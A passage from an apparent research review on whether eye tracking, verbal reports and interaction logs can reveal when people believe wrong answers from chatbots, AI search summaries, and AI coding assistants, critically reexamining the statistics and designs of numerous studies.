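*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) used webcams to track the gaze of 59 online workers as they read complete chatbot replies. The workers asked four language models about topics such as those in popular Wikipedia articles. On average, they paid more attention to the early part of a reply. They read short replies quickly and went back over them, but spent longer on the opening of long ones. When two replies appeared side by side, they concentrated on the opening words of the right-hand reply and the upper middle of the left-hand one.

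People varied widely around these averages. Some read steadily to the end, some went back partway through, and some barely read the reply at all. The first group would be far more likely than the third to see a qualification in the last paragraph. The study probably understates how many people skim, because the researchers used low rates of looking at the text to help identify poor data. They then checked those workers' written summaries and removed 24 people. This is a reasonable way to exclude faulty recordings and careless work, but some of those people may have been ordinary users who didn't read much.

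Mouse movements followed gaze closely in medium and long replies, which people had to scroll through, but only weakly in short ones. Predictions of which of two replies a person would prefer were about 64% accurate with both signals, compared with 55% from the text alone. This may help companies train models, but people can prefer a reply that is wrong.

Pupil measurements have produced little so far. In *From Queries to Prompts*, Zubair, Alhassan and Bello (2025) had 24 people look for facts and explore topics with Microsoft's Copilot and with Google, and analysed data from 22 of them. Pupil size barely differed between Copilot and Google for finding facts (2.62 mm against 2.61 mm, p = .70) or exploring (2.58 mm against 2.60 mm, p = .16), and the differences in time were not significant either. The abstract nevertheless describes a higher mental load with Copilot for finding facts and a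 lower one for exploring. In reported workload, the only significant difference was greater frustration with Copilot when finding facts. The researchers also treated the whole browser window as one area of interest, so their analysis can't show which part of a reply anyone read.

Evidence on clicks is mixed. Researchers at HEC Montréal compared searches with and without AI Overviews and found no significant effect on clicks or on how useful people considered the results. Their account, republished by Stuff (2025), does not give the number of participants, and a small study could easily miss an effect. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) used a month of browsing data from 900 Americans, who clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. Google does not show overviews at random, so the kinds of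 question people asked may explain part of this gap.

In the same data, people clicked a source cited in the overview in 1% of visits, so removing those links in the Melbourne study may have changed few clicks. It could still have changed what people believed, as visible web addresses may have done in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

### Adding errors and belief probes

Allawati and colleagues measured attention and had participants rate the search in questionnaires, but did not ask them to answer the question. A study of misleading answers does not need to settle whether eye movements can reveal belief if it also asks people what they believe.

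Such a study could use the same pages. For each task, the researchers would write two versions of the summary that differed in a single fact. In the charity task, one version would give the correct average donation and the other a wrong but plausible one. Each participant would see the correct version for five randomly chosen tasks and the wrong version for the other five. The researchers would restore the source links in the summaries and make sure that at least one ordinary search result showed the correct information in its snippet, so that participants could discover the error.

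After each task, participants would state the average donation and how likely they thought their answer was to be right. A random half would also answer before seeing the page, to identify people who were already wrong, and the other half would serve as a comparison. The difference in final answers between the correct and incorrect versions would show how many false beliefs the error had caused or strengthened.

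The gaze record would help locate the step where this happened. A participant who gives the wrong figure without looking at the links had no chance to notice the contradiction. One who looks at the correct snippet for several seconds and still gives the wrong figure either did not take the number in or trusted the summary more. Moving the evidence closer to the claim might help in the first case but would do little in the second.

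But people choose where to look, so those who read the links may be more careful in other ways. To test whether seeing the correct figure changes beliefs, the researchers would have to randomize which participants are shown it, for instance by including it in the first snippet for only half of them.

With 36 people and five seeded errors each, the study would produce 180 judgements of wrong summaries. If judgements by the same person had a correlation of 0.2, these would be equivalent to about 100 independent judgements (180 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.2)). An acceptance rate of 50% would then have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. That is enough to estimate roughly how often people accept the errors, but comparing snippets or layouts would need many more participants.

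## Can eye movements show that a reader believes a false answer?

A belief probe interrupts the user and may prompt her to check the answer, whereas an eye tracker can record in the background. Several research groups have therefore tried to infer trust, doubt or agreement from gaze, but the results are poor for finding misled users. In the study that came closest to testing this, software using readers' eye movements could barely distinguish those who accepted wrong advice from those who rejected it.

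### What a long look can mean

The eye-mind assumption links a long fixation to processing, not to belief, and the same fixation can reflect several states of mind. If the engineer looks at the figure of 28.0 for a long time, she may doubt it, she may be struggling to relate it to the units she works in, or she may be interested because it is the number she came for. If she looks at "bituminous" for a long time instead, the most likely reason is that the word is long and uncommon. Only doubt concerns belief, and she could decide a second later that the figure is right.

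Researchers can rule out some of these explanations by showing readers two versions of a reply that differ only in one number. Interest and difficulty are harder to rule out, because a surprising number tends to be more interesting and harder to reconcile with what the reader knows.

Even well-established influences on gaze explain very little of it. For example, people look longer at words that are hard to predict from the context, but *Eye Movement Features Can Predict Human Preferences on Machine-Generated Texts* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of only 0.07 between how unpredictable a word was and how long people looked at it. In that study, 38 students read pairs of short texts by language models and said which they preferred. The students were not looking for errors, and nobody tested whether they had understood the texts.

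The study's results also depended on the choice of measure. Texts that judges in an earlier dataset had preferred got more viewing time per pixel, but texts with a longer total fixation time were less likely to be preferred. He and colleagues had predicted that good texts would get less time per pixel because they would be easier to read. Readers did go back over good texts more often, as they had predicted, although other researchers usually treat such backward movements as a sign of difficulty.

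### Health answers with switched labels

Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding trust toward human versus AI-generated health information*, separated who wrote an answer from who readers thought wrote it. They took 75 health questions that professionals had answered and had OpenAI's GPT-4 answer them at a similar length. Two researchers compared GPT-4's answers with the professionals' and kept only the GPT-4 answers they both accepted. Each answer then appeared under the label "Human Professionals" or "Artificial Intelligence", regardless of who wrote it. Participants did not know that a label could be false.

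In an online survey, 142 people each read six answers and rated them from 1 to 5 on 13 statements, such as "The information is reliable". In a laboratory, 40 other people each read 12 answers while an eye tracker and sensors recorded their gaze, heartbeat, skin conductance and skin temperature. The table shows average trust.

| | Online survey | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Written by professionals | 3.89 | 3.62 |
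| Written by GPT-4 | 3.97 | 3.85 |
| Labelled as written by professionals | 4.04 | 3.80 |
| Labelled as written by AI | 3.82 | 3.67 |

People trusted GPT-4's answers slightly more than the professionals', and trusted any answer slightly less when its label mentioned AI. All these differences were statistically significant, but none was larger than a quarter of a point.

Sun and colleagues planted no medical errors, so a high rating was usually reasonable and does not indicate a false belief about health. The false labels could have misled participants about who wrote an answer, but the trust questionnaire had no question about authorship. Participants were not told to look for errors, but after the first answer they knew they would have to judge each text's objectivity and reliability, which probably made them read more critically than they would at home.

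The researchers had usable gaze data from 38 people and divided the screen into three areas: the label, the answer and the rating scale. They ran 45 tests, checking whether each of five gaze measures in each area varied with the true author, the label or the combination of the two. At the usual threshold of .05, about two of the 45 tests would be significant by chance if nothing had any effect. The researchers therefore applied a correction that limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

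Fifteen of the tests were significant before the correction and seven afterwards, all seven concerning the label area. Fixation duration there and pupil size varied with the true author, the label and their combination, while the number of saccades varied only with the label. In separate pairwise comparisons of conditions, Sun and colleagues found more fixations on the answer when its label named AI, and concluded that people were judging the content more closely. Their main analysis does not support this (corrected p = .91).

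The results for the label area are also hard to interpret. The researchers conclude that people paid less attention to AI labels, but the coefficients for fixation duration were −38 for the label and +71 for the interaction between the label and the true author. If the model was coded in the usual way, an AI label shortened fixations by 38 units for one kind of author and lengthened them by 33 or 34 for the other.

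People who fixated longer on the labels gave higher trust ratings. But the team averaged each person's data over all 12 answers before calculating this correlation, so it compares more trusting people with less trusting people. It does not show that someone who looks at a label for a long time trusts the answer below it.

The body sensors added little. Participants' skin was warmer when the label named AI and when GPT-4 had written the answer. Sun and colleagues first interpret this as a sign of more emotional arousal or stress, and later in the article as a sign of less. Three of the 18 tests on the sensor data were significant, with p-values between .022 and .029, but they did not correct for multiple tests, and none would have remained significant under the correction used for the gaze data. No bodily measure correlated with trust.

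Finally, the team trained ten models to predict whether a person's trust in an answer was above or below the median. With gaze data alone, the best model was right 73% of the time and the worst 51%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Choosing the best of ten after seeing the results makes the method look somewhat better than it is. A model of this kind might detect that a reader is satisfied, but that would not show that the reader was misled, because the answer could be correct.

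### Predicting who accepts wrong advice

Xin Sun also led a study that did include wrong answers, *Eyes Can't Always Tell* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026). In it, 54 people judged whether 12 claims were true or false, with supporting evidence for each claim on the screen. Four claims came without AI advice, four with correct advice and four with wrong advice, made by reversing the correct recommendation. After each claim, participants rated their confidence and mental effort from 1 to 7. If there had been advice, they also had to say whether it was correct. They were therefore looking for errors throughout, and could check the advice against the evidence beside it.

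| | No advice | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 78% | 77% | 82% |
| Average confidence | 5.22 | 5.93 | 5.79 |
| Average mental effort | 3.56 | 3.18 | 3.38 |

Wrong advice did not measurably mislead people. They made the wrong decision 18% of the time with wrong advice and 22% with no advice, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both kinds of advice made them more confident.

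Participants fixated more often on the claim and evidence when the advice was wrong than when it was correct. Since 82% of the decisions were right, this average mostly describes people who resisted the wrong advice, and it doesn't show whether those who accepted it had doubts. To find a sign of false belief, a study would have to compare people who accepted wrong advice with people who rejected it.

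Sun and colleagues trained seven kinds of model to predict whether a person's decision was right and whether their confidence and mental effort were high or low. Some models received only gaze and pupil data, some received only questionnaire answers (demographics, experience with AI, knowledge of AI and general trust in technology), and some received both. To simulate a new user, the researchers trained each model on everyone except one person, tested it on that person, and repeated this for every participant. The software would therefore need a new user's questionnaire answers, but no earlier recordings of their eyes.

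For decisions made with wrong advice, the best models using both kinds of data were right 82% to 85% of the time. This sounds impressive until one considers a model that ignores its data and always predicts a right decision. That model would score about 82%, because people were right that often. The researchers also report F1, a score that combines two kinds of accuracy. For a model that always predicts "right", it depends only on the share p of decisions that were right:

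F1 = 2p ÷ (1 + p)

With p at 0.82, F1 is 0.90, and most of the models scored 0.90 or 0.91.

A better measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen right decision than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would get 0.50 and a perfect model 1.00. The table shows the highest AUC among the seven models.

| What the model predicted | Gaze only | Questionnaire only | Both |
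|---|---|---|---|
| High or low mental effort | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| High or low confidence | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Right or wrong decision, all claims | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Right or wrong decision, wrong advice only | 0.61 | not reported | 0.58 |

For wrong advice, the seven models scored from 0.46 to 0.61 with gaze alone and from 0.49 to 0.58 with both kinds of data. These figures are close to chance, although Sun and colleagues write that gaze can predict the accuracy of decisions relatively reliably. Across all the claims, the questionnaire did at least as well as gaze with every kind of model.

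The study is too small to rule out a weak signal. With 54 people each given four pieces of wrong advice, an 18% error rate gives only about 39 wrong decisions to train a model on. Errors that fooled more people might also produce a clearer signal.

The better results for effort and confidence may be partly due to the study's design. The gaze data included fixations on the panel where participants entered their ratings, so the models were given information about how people looked at the scale while answering. Chatbot users have no such scale to look at. Sun and colleagues also caution against treating gaze as a proxy for what a person is thinking.

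Some researchers use gaze to study checking instead. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RelEYEance*, recorded people monitoring drones with AI assistance. They argue that outcomes alone may not show whether someone verified the AI's messages, since a person who accepts every message will look competent as long as the AI is right. Mohamed Selim, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Do You (Dis)agree With Me?*, model users' unspoken disagreement with an AI and discuss the privacy risks of continuously monitoring people's gaze and faces. Checking is easier to observe than belief because it involves looking at particular places. But a person can check a claim against the evidence, misread the evidence and still believe the claim.

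### An invented example of rereading

Even a sign that is much more common among doubters can be a poor guide to an individual. Take some invented numbers. A chatbot gives a wrong figure, and 60% of readers who doubt it go back and reread it, compared with 30% of readers who believe it. If d is the share of all readers who doubt the figure, Bayes' rule gives the probability that someone who reread it is a doubter:

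P(doubt given rereading) = 0.6d ÷ (0.6d + 0.3(1 − d))

| Share of all readers who doubt | Doubters among those who reread | Doubters among those who did not |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 13% |
| 50% | 67% | 36% |
| 80% | 89% | 70% |

In every row, doubters are twice as likely as believers to reread the figure. If only one reader in five doubts it, a researcher who counted every rereader as a doubter would be wrong about two-thirds of them. If four in five doubt it, most of the people who did not reread it also doubt it.

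Researchers have to ask similar readers what they believe to estimate the share of doubters, because the gaze record does not show it. They need the same responses to estimate the 60% and the 30%. All three numbers may change with the topic, the layout and the kind of reader, so a rate measured in one experiment may be wrong for another.

Combining several signs of doubt helps less than one might expect. Raising the probability of doubt from 20% to 90% means raising the odds from 1 to 4 up to 9 to 1, a 36-fold increase. If each sign were twice as common among doubters as among other readers, a researcher would need six independent signs. But measures of gaze are seldom independent. Someone who rereads a sentence will usually also make more fixations and saccades and spend longer on the page, so those four measures may provide little more evidence than one.

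### Readers who are not hunting for errors

A person who has to press "true" or "false" reads with a different purpose from someone who wants to know how to treat a burn. She is more likely to compare each claim with the evidence, and when she looks at a claim for a long time, she is more likely to be checking it. Software trained on the eye movements of people looking for errors could therefore give wrong results for ordinary users, whose long looks may have more to do with interest or difficulty.

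Much of the early work studied people who were looking for errors. In 2023, Maharaj and colleagues published a corpus of eye movements from five people who judged 500 examples for hallucinations, or unsupported statements. The readers concentrated on the most informative sentence and on important words within it, and the researchers used these patterns to improve software that detects hallucinations. This is a sensible use of expert attention, but we can learn little from it about readers who don't know that a text contains errors.

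Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces*, studied people as they read news and did not ask them to find errors. Everyone first read four articles with no mention of AI. One group then read eight articles under a one-line notice that AI had helped to edit or write them, and another read the same articles under a detailed notice that also described human review. The researchers told both groups to read the notice first. They had usable gaze data from 30 people.

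Readers fixated on an article for a total of about 59 seconds when it had a one-line notice about AI use and 49 seconds when it had a detailed one (adjusted p = .02), even though the detailed notice contained more text. Without a notice, the total was 53 seconds. Prajod and colleagues suggest that a short notice makes readers curious about what the AI did but gives no details, so they search the article for clues. Several participants said in interviews that the one-line notice was vague.

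But the two notices went to different people, with only about 15 in each group, so one group may have had slower readers. The team could have checked this from the first four articles, but the published average for those articles combines both groups. The reported effect size and test statistic also suggest that the analysis treated each article as a separate observation, as if each group had over 100 readers. That would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

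Even if the effect is real, its meaning is uncertain. The researchers measured gaze over the whole page, so they can't tell which sentences got the extra attention. They also didn't measure whether people believed the articles. A reader who searches for traces of AI might become more sceptical of the content, or might find nothing odd and feel reassured.

Pupil size was also ambiguous. Participants rated political articles as more demanding than lifestyle articles (10.4 versus 8.0 out of 30 when there was no notice), but their pupils were almost the same size for both. Prajod and colleagues suggest that curiosity about unfamiliar lifestyle topics may have widened pupils as much as the effort of reading about politics did.

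The study excluded six other people because they did not notice or read the notice in at least one session, despite instructions to do so. Excluding them makes sense in a study of how notices affect reading, but they would be among the most important participants in a study of misleading answers, since a warning cannot correct a reader who overlooks it.

### Looking without taking anything in

The eye-mind assumption fails most clearly when a reader's mind wanders. Reichle, Reineberg and Schooler (2010) had four students read Jane Austen's *Sense and Sensibility* and report when they noticed that they had stopped paying attention. During these lapses, the students' eyes kept moving along the lines, but their fixations were longer than usual and depended less on how long or rare each word was. A long fixation can therefore mean that the reader is processing a word less than usual.

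Readers often keep processing a difficult word after their eyes have moved on, which lengthens the fixation on the next word. An analyst who assumes that readers are always processing the word they are looking at would attribute the difficulty to the wrong place. This matters little when the area of interest is a whole paragraph, but it could matter a great deal when a study depends on a single number or the word "not".

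If the engineer's attention lapses, her eye movements could mislead a researcher about why she made a mistake. Suppose she is thinking about a meeting as her eyes pass over "per short ton", and she then treats the figure as per metric ton. The eye tracker records two or three fixations on those words, so a researcher might conclude that she read the unit but didn't know the difference between the two tons, and recommend adding a definition. But she never took in the unit, and making it more prominent would have helped her more.

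Software could in principle detect mindless reading by checking whether fixations still vary with the length and rarity of words, but it needs many more words than one short phrase contains. A question after the task ("Which unit was the figure in?") would reveal more, although the researcher should also ask about details that don't matter, so that the question doesn't give away the error.

### Knowing that the tracker is on

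People also control where they look, and may look at different things when their gaze is being recorded. In a 2011 experiment, Risko and Kingstone left people in a room with a swimsuit calendar. Those who wore an eye tracker looked at the calendar less than those who did not. Wearing the tracker seems to have affected people the way another person's presence would.

A later study by Nasiopoulos and colleagues (2015) found that this effect disappeared within ten minutes of someone first putting on a tracker, but came back when the researchers drew attention to the device again. Stopping a session to recalibrate could also bring it back. Letting people get used to the tracker before the first task that matters, and interrupting them as little as possible, should therefore reduce the problem.

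Neither experiment shows how tracking affects the reading of a chatbot's reply. A tracker fixed below a monitor, like the one in Sun and colleagues' health study, is easier to forget than one worn on the head, and a paragraph about coal is less embarrassing to look at than a swimsuit calendar. Tracking may instead lead someone who would normally skim a long reply to read all of it, to avoid seeming careless. Prajod and colleagues acknowledge that their laboratory may have encouraged people to read more carefully than they do at home. If so, eye-tracking studies would underestimate how often users miss a qualification in the last paragraph.

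In the health study, trust was lower in the laboratory than in the online survey, but the study can't show whether wearing sensors in the laboratory caused the difference. The laboratory participants also read answers by both kinds of author, while each survey participant read answers by only one kind.

Researchers could test the effect of tracking by giving two randomly assigned groups the same replies, including seeded errors, and telling only one group that the computer was tracking their gaze. They would compare the groups' final answers, scrolling and time on each page, which can be recorded without tracking everyone's eyes. If the tracked group scrolled further and accepted fewer errors, knowing about the tracker would have made them more careful. Like the think-aloud test, this test would need about 385 people in each group to detect a ten-point fall in acceptance, far more than the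 36 to 54 people in the laboratory studies of search pages, health answers and AI advice. Online studies with webcams could reach that number, but the browser's request for camera permission would remind every tracked participant that someone may be watching.

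## Programmers studied with eye tracking and verbal reports together

Eye movements alone are a poor guide to whether a reader believes a false answer, but they may reveal more when combined with speech and a record of actions. Programming suits this combination because researchers can check a belief such as "this code works" by running the code, and an editor can log every change a programmer makes.

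### Novices with two AI assistants

*The Widening Gap* (Prather, Reeves and colleagues, 2024) studied 21 students in an introductory course at a small US university. Each had 35 minutes to write a program that reads numbers until the user enters zero, then reports whether more of them were positive or negative. An automatic grader tested each submission. The students could use ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. They thought aloud while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. Researchers took notes during the task and interviewed the students afterwards.

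All but one student finished, in 17 minutes on average, but the researchers judged that ten of the 21 had struggled. They found five difficulties that an earlier study had identified in students working without AI:

- having a wrong idea of how to solve the right problem
- solving the wrong problem
- keeping a wrong idea of the problem even after rereading the description
- skipping stages of the work and losing track of where one is
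- refusing to abandon a wrong solution that seems nearly finished

They added three that involved the AI tools. Copilot's constant suggestions broke some students' concentration, and one student told it, "No, go away." Sometimes a tool led students towards a wrong solution. Other students had fallen behind in the course without realising it, and the tools helped them produce code they didn't understand.

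Students with difficulties accepted more of Copilot's suggestions, though the gap is smaller than in the paper's summary. The published average acceptance rates are 34.1% for students with difficulties and 24.5% for the rest. These figures match the individual results only if the student who ran out of time is counted as having no difficulties, but that student had five. Moving that student to the group with difficulties changes the averages to 32.5% and 25.1%.

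Prather and colleagues conclude that many of the struggling students finished with an "illusion of competence". One described using ChatGPT "more like a personal tutor than an answer solver", but copied its code and then asked the researcher how a loop stops. Another said ChatGPT had helped validate an initial solution, although it had supplied most of it. A third student, who also copied ChatGPT's code, did not show this illusion and said, "I really don't understand code at all." The researchers inferred understanding from what students said and did, without testing whether the students could explain or rewrite their programs.

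The study also can't show that AI widened the gap between strong and weak students. In the earlier study, 11 of 31 students failed to finish the same problem without AI, compared with one of 21 here, so the gap in completion narrowed. The gap in understanding may have widened, but showing this would require a test without the tools.

### One student's session, step by step

P21, one of the struggling students, formed a false belief that several traces help to locate. The table lines up what Prather and colleagues report about the main steps.

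| On the screen | Where P21 looked | What P21 said | What P21 did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem description and sample tests | Read all of it | "Okay, cool." | Deleted the warm-up program |
| Long Copilot suggestion for a different problem | Not at the suggestion | Not reported | Wrote a comment describing the program |
| Copilot suggestion of five variables, one per number | Not reported | "I'm guessing it's just four entries." | Accepted it and deleted the fifth |
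| Four similar blocks of code, one per number | Not reported | "That looks like that's it!" | Tried the sample tests and submitted |
| Grader's report of 1 test passed out of 25 | Read the test that passed | "Gonna need a while loop." | Replaced the blocks with a loop |
| Loop with a faulty condition | Not reported | "while num is bigger than 0 and less than 0" | Ran it, then asked ChatGPT what was wrong |
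| ChatGPT's explanation and corrected code | At the code, not the explanation | Not reported | Imitated the code and passed every test |

The misunderstanding probably occurred at the third step, when P21 decided that the program would receive exactly four numbers. The description allowed any number. An editor log would show that P21 accepted five variables and deleted one, but the reason comes from P21's spoken guess.

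Prather and colleagues blame Copilot for this belief, but the sample test also contributed, because P21 kept four variables to match the four numbers in it. Copilot may have suggested using a separate variable for each number, or P21 may already have had that idea. A belief probe just before the suggestion appeared could have distinguished these possibilities, though it might also have prompted P21 to reread the description.

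The later remark about the loop reveals a second mistake. No number is both greater than zero and less than zero, so the loop could never run. P21 read the condition aloud without noticing the contradiction, which shows that putting code into words doesn't always expose an error.

Eye tracking adds the most information at the last step. The final program passed every test, and a chat log would contain a helpful explanation just before that success. The eye tracker showed that P21 skipped the explanation and went straight to the code, so the explanation can't have helped, though P21 might have understood the correction from the code alone.

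Gaze showed almost the opposite for another student, P17. The student kept putting pieces of ChatGPT's program into the wrong places in the program in the editor, despite looking back and forth between the two in a way that might suggest careful comparison. Only the edits revealed that P17 didn't understand how the pieces fitted together.

### How the traces line up

Researchers need recordings with synchronized timestamps to make a table like P21's. The software that Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) used in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* recorded each editing action to the millisecond, with its file and often its line. It also matched gaze to individual words in the code. One sample record shows a gaze resting for 286 milliseconds on the name "printSummaryView" in line 26. The software saved the whole file whenever a participant opened, changed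 or closed it, so the researchers could reconstruct the code as it stood at any moment.

*GAZEAIDE* (Albarazi, Zakharov and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool that does something similar with a webcam. It stores the on-screen text and an estimate of which parts of the code a developer viewed and for how long. A browser add-on records conversations with an AI assistant, and researchers can replay the viewing history. As with other webcam recordings, it would be risky to draw conclusions about a single line.

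Even exact timestamps don't show which fixation a remark refers to. A programmer who says "that's wrong" may mean the line she is looking at or one she read five seconds earlier. If she also edits one of those lines or names a variable in it, researchers can link the remark to her fixation on that line. Otherwise, they should treat the match as uncertain.

### Telling developers that AI wrote the code

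Tang and colleagues had 28 people, mostly students, find and repair errors in three Java projects containing code by Copilot. They told only a randomly chosen half where the code came from. Eleven of the other 14 later said they hadn't realised that AI had written the code.

| Average | Told | Not told | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors repaired | 57.7% | 44.6% | .042 |
| Time looking at code and instructions (total fixation time) | 254 s | 207 s | .050 |
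| Time reading the task document | 49 s | 67 s | .029 |
| Searches and jumps through the code | 4.6 | 2.8 | .078 |
| Self-reported effort | 6.4 | 5.6 | .042 |

People who knew the code's origin repaired more errors, and they seem to have searched harder and found the work more demanding. But the evidence is fairly weak. The difference in repairs has a rough 95% interval of 0.5 to 26 percentage points. Tang and colleagues also compared the groups on about two dozen measures and treated p-values up to .10 as partial evidence. At that threshold, chance alone would produce two or three differences. They found ten, so chance probably doesn't explain them all, but it could explain the result for searches.

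The team also concludes that informed participants focused more on the prompts, which appeared as comments in the code. But it reports a higher ratio of time on code to time on comments for that group, which would mean the opposite. The researchers may have swapped the two terms when labelling the ratio.

Participants had to announce when they thought they had finished each repair. An announcement followed by a failed test would show that the participant wrongly believed the repair worked, and that this belief began no later than the announcement. Tang and colleagues report only how many errors participants repaired, not how often they announced a repair that didn't work.

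### When looking time and scanning disagree

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tested how labelling code as written by an AI tool affected reviews by 32 software professionals from 20 organisations. Each participant reviewed four short Python files, two of which had one or two segments with this label. People had written all the code before AI coding tools were common. Each segment had the label for some participants and not for others, so the researchers could compare reviews of identical code.

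People looked longer at labelled code, particularly when it was complex. The label added about 5 seconds to the 15 they spent on one six-line segment, and 15 seconds, or 60%, to the time for a 25-line segment. Many said in interviews that they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, but the average length of their saccades, the jumps between fixations, hardly changed. Khojah and colleagues treat short saccades as a sign of careful line-by-line reading, so they conclude that people spent more time without being more thorough.

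This conclusion depends on what saccade length measures. Someone who reads a function twice, at the same pace and in the same order, doubles her looking time without changing her average saccade length. Most people would call that more thorough than reading it once. The two traces therefore don't contradict each other, and the participants may have described their behaviour correctly. The disagreement does rule out the simple explanation that the label made people read in smaller steps.

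The label also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used the prompt in their review. Some repeatedly compared it with the code, which takes time whoever wrote the code. The label may therefore have affected participants partly by giving them a description to check the code against, and not only by telling them where the code supposedly came from. Using a label without a prompt would separate these two effects.

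A third measure, the number of faults participants found, could show whether the extra time was useful. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files and asked participants to write review comments, but chose not to score how many faults they found. If participants found more faults in labelled code, saccade length would be a poor measure of thoroughness here, and if they didn't, their sense of having been careful would seem mistaken.

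### Supervising coding agents

Copilot originally suggested a few lines at a time, but newer coding agents plan a change, edit many files and run tests by themselves. Developers can't read everything these agents produce, so they have to decide what to check. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers start supervising agents while configuring them and planning the work, and continue through verification. A recording that starts when the finished code appears could therefore miss a misunderstanding that began during planning.

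*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of supervision with 36 people. Each used an agent to write six short Python functions while smart glasses recorded their gaze. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a planted error that the automatic checks didn't catch. The instructions warned participants that passing these checks did not guarantee correct code.

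In one task, the agent had to add up a gym member's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal the error, because the total should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not. The researchers went through the logs of 71 attempts at tasks with hidden errors to see how far each participant got.

| Stage reached | Attempts (of 71) |
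|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required check | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error | 30 |
| Corrected it | 26 |

Participants corrected two more errors in other ways, for a total of 28. Most of the failures came from checks that could not have exposed the error, such as asking the agent whether its code was right. In five attempts, the participant produced a result that showed the error but misread that result. Someone who only counted checks would have missed both problems.

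Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had missed an error. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 attempts in which they left the error in place. One explained that when the checks passed, they "assumed the solution was correct." Eleven of the 12 people missed the hardest error, yet average confidence on that task was 4.08, almost the same as the average for all the tasks with hidden errors (4.13).

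Ratings of thoroughness were somewhat more useful. Among the 16 people who corrected one hidden error and missed the other, the average rating was 0.93 points higher for the task they got right. However, they gave the ratings after finishing, so the higher ratings may partly reflect the extra work of finding and fixing an error. The same problem affects time on the task, which averaged 10.8 minutes when people succeeded and 5.8 when they didn't.

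The gaze results conflicted. Across all attempts, people made fewer fixations per minute when they corrected the error than when they missed it (147 against 167). But the 16 people who succeeded once and failed once made about seven more per minute when they succeeded. The first comparison mixes differences between people with differences between attempts, while the second compares each person only with themselves. A system that used the overall pattern to warn inattentive users might warn the wrong ones.

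After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had worked. After this feedback, they corrected 51% of hidden errors, up from 28%. They were no more likely to check the code, but they recognised more of the errors. Practice may explain part of the improvement, since there was no group without feedback.

In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) used a much larger program of about 67,000 lines. Ten experienced developers who had never seen the code had up to two and a quarter hours to add features with Copilot's agent. The researchers recorded prompts and screens, ran 136 tests on the results and asked the developers to explain their process and solutions. Three language models graded the explanations against the code each developer had produced.

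One developer passed 112 tests but scored 0 out of 14 for understanding, and said, "I didn't really look at any files." Another passed only 31 tests but scored 10. The first developer understood little but was aware of this. A researcher who equated poor understanding with being misled would have wrongly concluded that this developer held a false belief.

Even the four developers who did well on both measures had source code open for only 1.5% of the session, or at most about two minutes. They spent far more time watching the agent work and trying out the application. But Qiao and colleagues had no eye tracker, and acknowledge that a developer can leave a window open while looking elsewhere. An eye tracker could show whether a developer watching the agent was reading its output, but researchers would still need the explanations to find out what she had understood.

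### Reports prompted by a replay

Researchers can let programmers work in silence, then replay the session and ask what they were thinking. This avoids any effects that talking might have during the task. Some replays show only the screen, while others add a moving dot to show where the programmer was looking.

*The Validity of the Stimulated Retrospective Think-Aloud Method* (Guan, Lee and colleagues, 2006) compared people's retrospective verbal reports with eye-tracking records. In both simple and complex tasks, people described objects in the order they had looked at them. This supports what people say about the order of their attention, but it doesn't verify the reasons they give, because eye tracking doesn't record reasons.

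People also tended to say little about a task when they were struggling with it, and to describe it in abstract terms. Guan and colleagues suggest using such passages as a sign of trouble. But the missing detail is a serious problem for a study of misleading answers, because a programmer may say least about the moment when the code stopped making sense to her.

Russo and colleagues got less encouraging results for retrospective reports, finding substantial forgetting or invention in all four of their tasks, including mental addition. Both results can be right, because recalling which parts of a page one used is easier than recalling the steps of a calculation. A replay can help people recall what they used on the page even if it contains no trace of the steps in their calculation.

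Adding gaze to the replay may prompt people to say more. In one experiment, in *Gaze Path Stimulation in Retrospective Think-Aloud*, people who watched their gaze produced more verbal data, and more informative data, than people who thought aloud during the task. The groups also differed in when they spoke, so gaze may not be the reason. In *Eye tracking in retrospective think-aloud usability testing*, Elbabour, Alhadreti and Mayhew compared replays with and without gaze in a study of 24 people. They found both effective, and discuss distraction and silence among the effects of showing gaze.

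A gaze replay also gives people information they may not have remembered. If the dot crosses ChatGPT's explanation, a student may say she read it, even if she wasn't paying attention. She could also describe the order of her fixations just by watching the dot, so comparing her account with the eye-tracking record would no longer test her memory.

To get round this, the researcher could first play the screen recording alone and ask, "What were you thinking here?", then show the gaze and note what the person adds or changes. For P21, the replay could pause when Copilot suggested five variables. The question should not mention how many numbers the program had to accept, and ideally the student would answer before learning the grader's result. Otherwise P21 might claim to have suspected all along that four was wrong.

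### The burden of recording everything

Each extra method can interfere with the others. The students in Prather and colleagues' study had to write code, talk and deal with Copilot's suggestions at the same time. One said that Copilot "overloaded my brain" and made it hard to remember a thought. The suggestions may well have been the main cause, but talking could have added to the load. Talking can also affect the gaze record, because someone who reads a line aloud is likely to look at it for longer.

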